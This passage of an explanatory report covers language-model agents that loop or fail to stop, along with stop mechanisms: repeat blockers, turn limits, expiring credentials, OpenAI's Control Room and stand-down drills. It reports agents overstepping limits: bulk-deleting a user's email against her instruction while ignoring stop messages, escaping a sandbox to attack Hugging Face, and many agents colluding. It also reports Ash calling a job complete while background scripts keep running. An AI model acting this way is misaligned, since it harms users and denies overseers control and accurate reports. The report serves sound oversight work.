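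1 − (1 − 0.033)^12 = 0.33

The comparison is rough, since the 3.3 per cent covers only the latest call and the steps aren't independent, but it shows that an agent can use its record well at almost every step and still loop in many of its runs.

### Why forgetting and remembering can both sustain repetition

When compaction removes the record of a completed call but leaves the task that prompted it in the instructions, the agent makes the call again. This isn't strictly a latch, because the trigger has in effect come back. The repeated call restores the record, but a later compaction can remove it again, so the agent could keep repeating the work at intervals.

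Savadikar and colleagues report a similar problem in web agents that rewrite their memory at every step. These agents lost corrections and then repeated their mistakes. An agent that could only add to its memory succeeded about 4 percentage points more often.

Better records don't remove the problem, though. Under compaction, 25.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that was still verbatim in the context. In another 32.1 per cent, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. When Chen and colleagues used summaries with an explicit list of past actions, 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of runs still looped, compared with 57.3 per cent with the ordinary summary.

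An accurate record might even help keep a repeated sequence going. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated puzzle with four moving parts, in which the position of some parts locks others in place. The model had 20 moves to free one particular part. With accurate reports of what each move had done, it succeeded in 23.3 per cent of trials and often went back to a sequence of moves it had already tried.

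They then made some of the reports false at random. The success rate peaked at roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times the original rate, when 40 per cent of reports were false. At that noise level, trials with repeated sequences were also about 26 per cent less common than with accurate reports. A false report changes the text the model is continuing, which may be enough to interrupt a pattern.

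Zenkri and Brock treat this mechanism as plausible but unproven. They found a correlation between repetition and failure, with only 30 trials at each noise level and a model that is now old. The result suggests that an agent can have accurate information and still repeat itself without making progress, but it doesn't justify feeding an agent false reports to prevent repetition.

There is also some evidence that loops become more likely as a run goes on. Even with the complete history, looping actions made up 2.3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's first five steps and 13.9 per cent of steps 15 to 19. Self-reinforcement could explain this increase, but it could also arise because later steps have more earlier calls to repeat and because runs that last that long are often those in which the agent is already struggling.

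One clear record of a completed call therefore seems to make an agent less likely to repeat it, while a history full of repeats may make further repeats more likely. When an agent repeats itself, an engineer should check what its latest input contained before adding to the history or trimming it.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues used the loops as training examples. They paired each looping action with the first different action later in the same run that did not loop, then trained the model to prefer that later action at the point where it had looped. Finding these pairs doesn't require knowing the right answer to the task, and 82.6 per cent of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

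The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with its original version. For each pair, it reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(0.05 × (P − R))

P is the change in the log-probability of the preferred action since training began, R is the same change for the rejected action, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, P and R are both zero and the loss is 0.69.

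In one training run, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. So P is −7.1, R is −92.0, and the loss at those averages is about 0.014. The preferred action also became less likely, though by far less than the looping action, so the training worked by suppressing the repeat. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred actions, 37.7 per cent of runs still looped.

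These are the results of the full method with summaries above 4,096 tokens:

| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85 per cent of its looping runs and 68 per cent of the others. Removing most of the loops barely changed its success rate, so looping seems to have been mainly a sign that this model couldn't solve the task, rather than the reason it failed. Loops may have caused some of the larger models' failures, because those models solved more tasks after training.

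Some of the improvement for Qwen3-8B comes from ending tasks sooner. At points where the original agent had looped, the trained model ended the task 24.0 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent before training. This did no measurable harm on the 164 tasks that the trained model answered fastest. Both models solved 30.1 per cent of those runs, but the trained model took 2.7 steps on average and the untrained model took 13.0. Shorter runs don't explain all of the improvement, because looping actions also fell from 22.3 to 4.1 per cent of steps 5 to 9.

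With a higher learning rate, only 0.7 per cent of runs looped, but the agent took just 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3 per cent of tasks. An agent that stops almost immediately has little chance to repeat anything. As with the rover's takeovers, a low loop rate is an improvement only if the agent still finishes its work.

Training also reduced useful repeats (those that returned something new) from 10.6 to 5.8 per cent of steps. An agent that monitors a changing system needs to repeat its checks.

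The results outside CodeGym were mixed. Chen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B on loops from several kinds of task. On a web research benchmark, its loop rate fell from 22.4 to 1.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the loop rate fell from 73.7 to 40.9 per cent, but the success rate also fell, from 7.0 to 5.8 per cent. The method looks promising for agents whose loops mostly waste time, though its designers ran all of these tests themselves.

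### Blocking the repeat

A simpler remedy is an interlock between the model and its tools. Chen and colleagues built a blocker that refuses any call the agent has already made, and returns the earlier result with a warning. They ran it with the untrained and the trained Qwen3-8B:

| Agent | Tasks with a proposed repeat | Tasks with an executed loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
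| Untrained | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
| Untrained, with blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Trained | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| Trained, with blocker | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

The blocker, like a guard switch placed after the latch in a motor starter, stopped nearly all the repeats from running, but the untrained model kept generating them. The blocker didn't reduce computation, because the model still wrote out every refused call. The model used about 24,900 tokens per task with the blocker and 23,900 without it.

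Whether it matters that the agent keeps trying depends on the action. If an agent tries to pay the same invoice twice, blocking the second payment is valuable even if the agent tries five more times. If the repeated action is a harmless search, blocking it prevents only a small part of the waste.

Returning an earlier result can also mislead the agent. If a file has changed since the first call, the agent receives the old contents, so the blocker acts like a sensor that holds its last value. It would be safer to let read-only calls through and block repeated calls that change something.

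Other measures during a run did little to reduce looping. Loops still occurred in 58.7 per cent of runs with a reminder when the agent seemed stuck, and in 55.3 per cent when the model was asked to criticise its own work. Making the model's choices more random raised the rate to 63.3 per cent. A turn limit would end such a run without changing what the model would do next.

### Short requests that become permanent processes

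An agent can also start a process that continues without it. Shapira and colleagues studied this with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, files, a command line and a scheduler. Before the test, two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tested whether they could produce a real loop.

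The two agents were called Ash and Flux, and the requests came from someone who owned neither. This person first asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped. The request included an end condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

Next, the person asked Ash to write the time of its last check to a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. When the person asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that were hard to kill. It then offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

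When the person asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation.

Finally, the person told each agent to reply whenever the other posted a message and to add a follow-up question. The agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. Each reply triggered the next, so clearing one agent's memory might not have ended the loop. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

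The nine-day exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as the untrained Qwen3-8B used on two or three CodeGym tasks. The agents were following their instructions, since the person had asked them to reply to every message and had not said when to stop. The exchange is therefore weak evidence that agents fall into endless conversations on their own.

The background scripts are more worrying, because Ash chose to use them for the job and then treated the job as finished. Anyone who later read the conversation would see a completed request, while the scripts kept running on the server. The closest industrial case is a latching relay that keeps a load on after its controller crashes.

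OpenClaw can also wake an agent without a new message. By default, it does this every 30 minutes so the agent can work through a checklist, and agents can schedule their own jobs. In this study, the scheduler often failed, and people prompted most of what the agents did. A more reliable scheduler would keep forgotten jobs running longer.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, an OpenClaw user named Summer Yue could not use her phone to stop her agent while it was deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog, with a description of her screenshot.

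Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

The agent then began running commands to delete mail in bulk. One included a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to her Mac mini to stop it. Her account ends there, but she presumably killed the process.

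Yue's explanation fits what is known about compaction, but the screenshot isn't enough to confirm it. The summary might have kept her instruction and the model might not have followed it, just as Qwen3-8B repeated calls that were still in its context. A copy of the summary would show whether the instruction was there.

Two OpenClaw features could have protected the instruction. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, and it adds certain files, including the agent's operating instructions, to the model's input on every turn. An instruction in one of those files would have remained in the input after compaction, but whether a chat instruction remained depended on what the agent saved and what the summary included.

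Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because a summary of older text could not have removed new messages. OpenClaw may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot fits both explanations. The first would require a way to deliver messages immediately, and the second would require a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to avoid being stopped.

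A third possibility is that the loop ran inside a single command, one of which contained the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The harness might then have had to wait for the loop to finish before the model could read anything new, so even a model that followed every instruction would have responded too late.

### A lost constraint, a repeated action or an orphaned process

From a phone, these failures can look the same, because in each the agent seems to ignore the fact that it should have stopped. They need different treatment:

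| Fault | What has gone | What continues | Likely effect of clearing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost constraint | The instruction that limited the task | The task, without its limit | Other limits may disappear too |
| Repeated action | The need for another result | The same call | May break the pattern, or make the agent start again |
| Orphaned process | The agent's involvement | A separate program | None |

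If Yue's explanation is right, her agent had lost a constraint. It wasn't looping in Chen and colleagues' sense, because each deletion changed the inbox and later searches could return different messages. A detector for repeated calls could therefore have missed the whole incident. The blocker could have missed it too, since an agent can delete one message after another without making the same call twice.

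Ash's two scripts are orphaned processes. Deleting Ash's conversation or closing only the agent would not end them, and a stop message would end them only if Ash then found and killed them. To find them, someone has to check what is running on the machine.

These faults can also occur in the same incident. An agent that has lost a constraint may start a background script to finish the forbidden work faster. Restoring the constraint would then correct the agent's next action but would not stop the script's deletions.

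## Limits, stop orders and resets for language-model agents

The model, the harness and anything else the agent has started can each keep running without the others, so stopping an agent may take several separate measures. They are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Measure | What it stops | What can keep running | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message | The model's next action, if the model obeys | Commands in progress, or the whole run | In everyday use, known to fail |
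| Repeat detector | Calls that match earlier ones | Harmful actions that differ each time | Tested on benchmarks |
| Turn, time or cost limit | The run, once it reaches the limit | Scripts and scheduled jobs the agent started | Common in agent software |
| Expiring permission | Access, once the permission lapses | Work that needs no permission | Available from cloud services, recommended for agents |
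| Ending the process | The agent's cycle on that machine | Separate programs, other machines | Ordinary computing practice |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Local work, requests already accepted | Ordinary computing practice |

The last two work best together. Revoking a password cuts off every program that relies on it, including ones nobody has found, but it won't stop a script that is deleting files on the machine it runs on.

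### Stop messages

A stop message works only if the harness delivers it and the model complies. The OpenClaw user whose agent was deleting her email sent several stop messages, but the agent kept deleting.

Long runs make this worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

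A harness can make a stop order much more reliable by blocking all further tool calls as soon as the order arrives, whatever the model writes next. The harness also has to accept the order while a command is running, or a long command will delay the stop.

An agent's reply that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the reply doesn't measure what is happening. To confirm the stop, someone has to check which programs are running and which requests are still arriving at other systems.

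### Repeat detectors

The DeLoop blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running, but the untrained model kept proposing them. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested whether a written warning would change the behaviour of small open models that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They used a set of desktop tasks called OSWorld. In one example, an agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty.

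Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated exactly the same action 61.5 per cent of the time after a detector added a warning to its input. It went on to fail in 92.8 per cent of cases. The researchers argue that small models often can't use written criticism to choose a different action, though larger ones may do better.

Their own method leaves less to the model. A simple rule flags an action that resembles recent ones, and the model checks whether it is stuck. The program then samples four possible next actions, discards any that match the loop, and lets the model choose from the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose modestly, from 32.8 to 34.8 per cent, averaged over five trials. The method doesn't guarantee an end to the loop, because the program runs the original action if every sampled one is unusable.

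For two of the three models, Lee and Choi also added a check against finishing too early: the agent may declare a task done only if all its sampled actions agree. This check contributed to a rise from 35.3 to 38.8 per cent for the larger Qwen model, but it also makes an agent harder to end, so a person's stop order should never depend on it.

### Turn, time and cost limits

A limit ends a run whether or not the agent is repeating its actions. Most of the popular frameworks (software libraries for building agents) offer one, but developers can leave it out or put it in the wrong place.

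Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agent programs with no effective bound. An effective bound is a limit on turns, time or cost that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model's choice to stop. Their clearest example comes from a project called bisheng, which runs this loop:

1. The program sends the message history to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the history.
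3. If the model's answer ended with a request for a tool, the program goes back to step 1.

The loop ends only when the model stops calling tools. It usually does so at some point, but nothing forces it to, and each search makes the history longer and the next call more expensive. The "break" command in the code exits only a smaller loop inside this one.

In the notation used for the motor starter, the program's rule is

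Continue = ToolRequested

and an effective bound changes it to

Continue = ToolRequested AND (turns used < 20)

The count has to cover everything that repeats. Suppose a writing agent may take 10 turns per draft, and a reviewing agent can send the draft back. If each new draft resets the count, the writer's total number of turns is unlimited. A limit of three drafts would cap it at 30. If the writer can also call a helper for up to 5 turns on each of its own turns, the helper may take another 150. A single limit on the total turns taken by all the agents is easier to get right than separate limits.

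A higher limit doesn't necessarily help the agent finish. When Lee and Choi doubled the limit from 50 to 100 steps, without using their own method, the three models' success rates went from 35.3 to 35.4 per cent, 32.8 to 33.4 per cent, and 27.2 to 26.1 per cent. But a limit of 15 steps cut off more runs that were not looping. The right limit depends on the task, and these models were small.

A turn limit needs a time limit as well, because a single turn can start a command that runs for hours. Neither limit will stop a background script that the agent has already launched unless the harness tracks such scripts and stops them too.

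#### How common are missing limits?

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches a program's code for these loops without running it. They applied it to 6,549 agent projects and found 340 candidate loops in 264 of them. A language model narrowed the list to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of those as failures, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to see, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

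The most common faults were uncapped retries (17) and uncapped repeated tool calls (16). In one project, the program prompts the model for a plan and prompts it again whenever it can't parse the response. If the model kept producing plans that couldn't be parsed, the loop would run indefinitely.

The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the share of agents that lack effective bounds. All the projects studied were public, written in Python and built on one of eight frameworks, so they are not a random sample of agents in use. The tool also misses cases. The researchers compared it with two other methods on the 264 projects and found seven more failures, but they didn't repeat that comparison on the other 6,285. When they ran the tool again, the language model discarded some genuine failures, leaving 64 in one run and 60 in another.

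The figure could also be too high for agents in use. The reviewers read the code but did not observe runaway agents, and a company might impose a time limit on its servers that doesn't appear in the code. The study is good evidence that real projects ship without effective bounds, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

A turn limit caps the number of turns an agent can take, while an expiring permission lapses unless a person or program confirms that the agent should continue. For example, a credential might let an agent edit a database for ten minutes. If the credential isn't renewed, the database rejects further edits. Jim Sherlock, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends such credentials, which cloud services already offer, so that agents don't run indefinitely.

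A hold-to-run button works on the same principle, and a program that renews the credential every nine minutes regardless of what the agent is doing is like tape holding the button down. Renewal should depend on evidence that the task is still wanted, and the agent shouldn't be able to grant the renewal itself.

The lifetime of a permission limits how long an agent can overrun. If an agent makes two calls a second and its permission has just been renewed for ten minutes, it can make 1,200 more calls before access lapses. A one-minute permission reduces that to 120, but brief faults in the renewal service will interrupt useful work more often.

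When the credential expires, the agent's process keeps running and can continue any work that doesn't need it. The database will also usually finish an edit it has already accepted. Expiry is therefore a good default for forgotten agents, but it is too slow for an emergency unless the credential's lifetime is very short.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop the output of any model in the company's research infrastructure. It covers model training, evaluation and data processing. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI has other ways to take down the models it serves to customers.

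The system works through a job number:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code obtains a number from Control Room.
2. The job includes that number whenever it asks a model for output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. After a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its requests.

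Researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs, so OpenAI put the check in the inference engines, where a bug in one experiment can't switch it off. There are far fewer engines than jobs, and they work in much the same way.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research process can keep running after it loses permission but can get no more output from the model. It might still carry out tool calls that the model wrote earlier. In the terms of the latching test, Control Room stops new commands but does not necessarily release the actuators.

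#### What 35 seconds allows

OpenAI says that model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj and CIOL measure this time from when Control Room receives the instruction, which could be later if a person makes the decision and then has to find the job. Neither description includes the time needed to notice the problem.

The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so the engines don't have to query Control Room for every request. An engine can use an old "yes" for a short time after the answer has changed to "no". The cache therefore works as a hold-last-value rule with a time limit. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

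Suppose a job makes two tool calls a second and the stop takes the full 35 seconds:

35 seconds × 2 calls per second = 70 calls

If another 20 calls are waiting in a queue that nobody clears, 90 calls can still run. The rate has to include every agent in the job. A hundred agents that each make one call every five seconds produce 20 calls a second, or 700 calls in 35 seconds.

Slow decisions can matter much more than this delay. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* describes an incident in September 2026 in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent making two calls a second would make 1,800 calls in 15 minutes and 18,000 in two and a half hours. In serious cases, OpenAI now lets the monitoring model order a stop without waiting for a person.

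#### If the switch itself fails

When Control Room is unavailable, the engines refuse all requests from research jobs. As with a railway track relay, permission lasts only while a working system keeps supplying it. A fault in Control Room can therefore halt every experiment it covers. At the time of the announcement, Control Room covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to add the rest within days.

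The protection also depends on every engine using the check, so OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for engines that don't. The Metrorail accident shows why this is worthwhile, since a fail-safe relay offered no protection once a signal reached it by the wrong path.

Control Room is in use, but the evidence for its performance comes from OpenAI. Clubic found no independent verification, and CIOL notes that the company hasn't published how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

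### Ending the process and revoking access

Ending the harness's process breaks the agent's cycle whether or not the model cooperates, because nothing then sends the history to the model or carries out its tool calls. But orphaned processes and scheduled jobs can survive. Many servers also run a program that restarts anything that crashes, so an operator may end an agent and find it running again a few seconds later. The operator has to turn off automatic restarts before ending the process.

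Running the agent on a temporary machine that does nothing else makes it much easier to end everything at once, because deleting the machine removes the agent and its local scripts together. Deletion also destroys evidence, so in an incident the operator should first disconnect the machine from the network and save a copy of it.

To stop an agent's work on other machines, the operator must revoke the agent's password or access key at the service that issued it, so that the service refuses every later request made with that credential. Deleting the agent's own copy of the key isn't enough if another copy exists. Revocation can't undo a payment or recall an email, and it may not cancel a long task that the service has already started.

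Revoking an agent's credentials affects only that agent if the credentials are its own. If it uses its owner's, revoking them also locks out the owner and any other programs that use them. Sherlock therefore recommends giving each agent a separate identity with permissions for its task. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and manage them in small groups, which also makes it quicker to find what to revoke.

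### Official guidance and stand-down drills

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months later, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published advice on such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence".

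The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. Many ordinary stuck agents would fall outside this definition. For example, an agent that repeats a harmless search all night wastes money but probably hasn't caused a control incident.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failures of their controls, and a monitor that goes down or is tampered with. The last case resembles a watchdog, since losing the monitor's signal is itself a reason to act.

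To contain agents, operators should give them only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations, and use single-use machines where possible. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also recommends mapping and restricting "persistence" mechanisms, meaning anything that could relaunch a program or reopen access later. An agent's forgotten scheduled job seems to be one of these mechanisms, even if the agent created it for an innocent reason.

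Before agents resume, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. Similarly, a machine's control may accept a reset only when its safeguards are working. Agent operators should go further than the machine rule and strengthen containment, because a system that has just failed may need more than a return to its earlier condition.

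These requirements are sensible, but they are guidance, and no trial has yet shown how well organisations that follow them can stop their agents. Parnes (2026) complained in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

#### Testing the stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving an agent access to any real system. In the drill, the organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has lost its access and is doing nothing.

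The drill has to include agents working together. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. A test of one agent could not have revealed this. Two agents may also each stop correctly when tested alone, but a waiting message from one could restart the other.

A useful drill would give the stop order at an awkward moment, such as during a long command or while calls are queued. The testers would then watch the systems the agent had been using and record when the last request arrived. They should keep watching for longer than the interval between scheduled jobs, because a job that runs every 30 minutes could still send a request after ten quiet minutes.

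The drill is still a proposal, and the article reports no results. It would cost little compared with the incidents it is meant to prevent, and it would produce the independent figures that systems such as Control Room lack.

### Restarting an agent

After a stop, the agent's old instructions and unfinished work may still be stored in several places, and any of them could bring the fault back if the operator just presses "continue". The agent should follow the machine-safety sequence of tripped, ready and running, in which clearing the fault makes it ready and a person then gives a new order to start.

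Before that order, the operator needs to deal with each store:

- **Queued tool calls.** Discard them, since the model chose them before the stop.
- **Scheduled jobs and background scripts.** Switch them all off, then restore only those that someone still wants.
- **Waiting messages.** Hold them for review, including messages from other agents, so that an old request doesn't restart the work.
- **History and summaries.** Save a copy for the investigation, then write a new brief with the task, its limits and the work that is known to be complete.
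- **Credentials.** Issue new ones that cover only the remaining work.

The new brief matters because the old summary may omit a constraint or record a mistake as fact. An empty history would be no safer, because an agent without a record of its completed calls is likely to repeat them, as in the DeLoop experiments.

These steps follow from how agents work, and no published trial appears to have compared them with alternatives. OpenAI's restarts have been gradual. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each job. After the September incident it paused training again, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the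 internet.

OpenAI chose a lighter procedure for the long-task model. A monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. That one decision both resets the stop and restarts the work. This is reasonable for a false alarm, but a user who sees many false alarms may stop reviewing them carefully.

#### Was the invoice paid?

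A restart is hardest when nobody knows whether the last action took effect. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice when its process ends. To make recovery possible, the harness logs a unique request number before it sends the payment and logs the result afterwards.

| Moment of the stop | Log shows | Payment made? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first log entry | Nothing | No |
| After the entry, before sending | Request number | No |
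| After sending, before recording the result | Request number | Perhaps |
| After recording the result | Number and result | As recorded |

The second and third cases look identical in the log. If the restarted agent assumes that the payment failed, it may pay twice, and if it assumes that the payment succeeded, it may leave the invoice unpaid. The harness therefore has to query the payment service for the status of that request number.

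Many payment services also recognise a repeated number and return the original result without paying again. Programmers call such a request idempotent because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The harness must reuse the old number after the restart, because the service would treat a new one as a new payment. If the pause was long, the harness should check whether the payment went through before resending the request, since a service may keep these numbers for only a limited time.

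Jobs with many parts need a similar check. If an agent was moving 100 files and stopped after about 60, a program should compare the two folders before any more files are moved. For a database, the harness can often group several changes into a transaction, which the database either completes entirely or cancels. Sending emails can't be grouped this way, so the agent should prepare them all as drafts and leave the sending to a separate step with its own log.

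### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause damage. If an agent is stopped after it takes an old server offline but before it starts the replacement, the company has neither. IT Brew raises the same objection to shutting down a whole model, because critical services may rely on it. When the AI is part of purchased software, it is also unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should have the authority to shut it down.

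US legislators are considering whether to require such a switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an emergency button. Both were still proposals when IT Brew reported on them in late October.

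The objection is a good reason to plan what a stop does, but not to omit the stop. An agent's task, like a cooling pump, can have a safe state other than "off". In the server example, the harness could keep the old server running until the new one has passed its checks, so that an interruption at any point would leave a working server.

Operators can also have two kinds of stop. An ordinary stop blocks new actions and either lets the current one finish or undoes it, within a fixed time. An emergency stop cuts off everything at once, even if that leaves some work unfinished. A simple, tested program should finish or undo the current action, because an agent that decides for itself when it has finished has the same problem as the bisheng loop.

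Narrow stops also reduce the damage. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch would be nearly impossible to implement, and he advises firms to control their own agents. Control Room can stop one job while the others continue. Before giving an agent a service that people depend on, the operator needs a fallback that can take over, such as an older program or trained staff.
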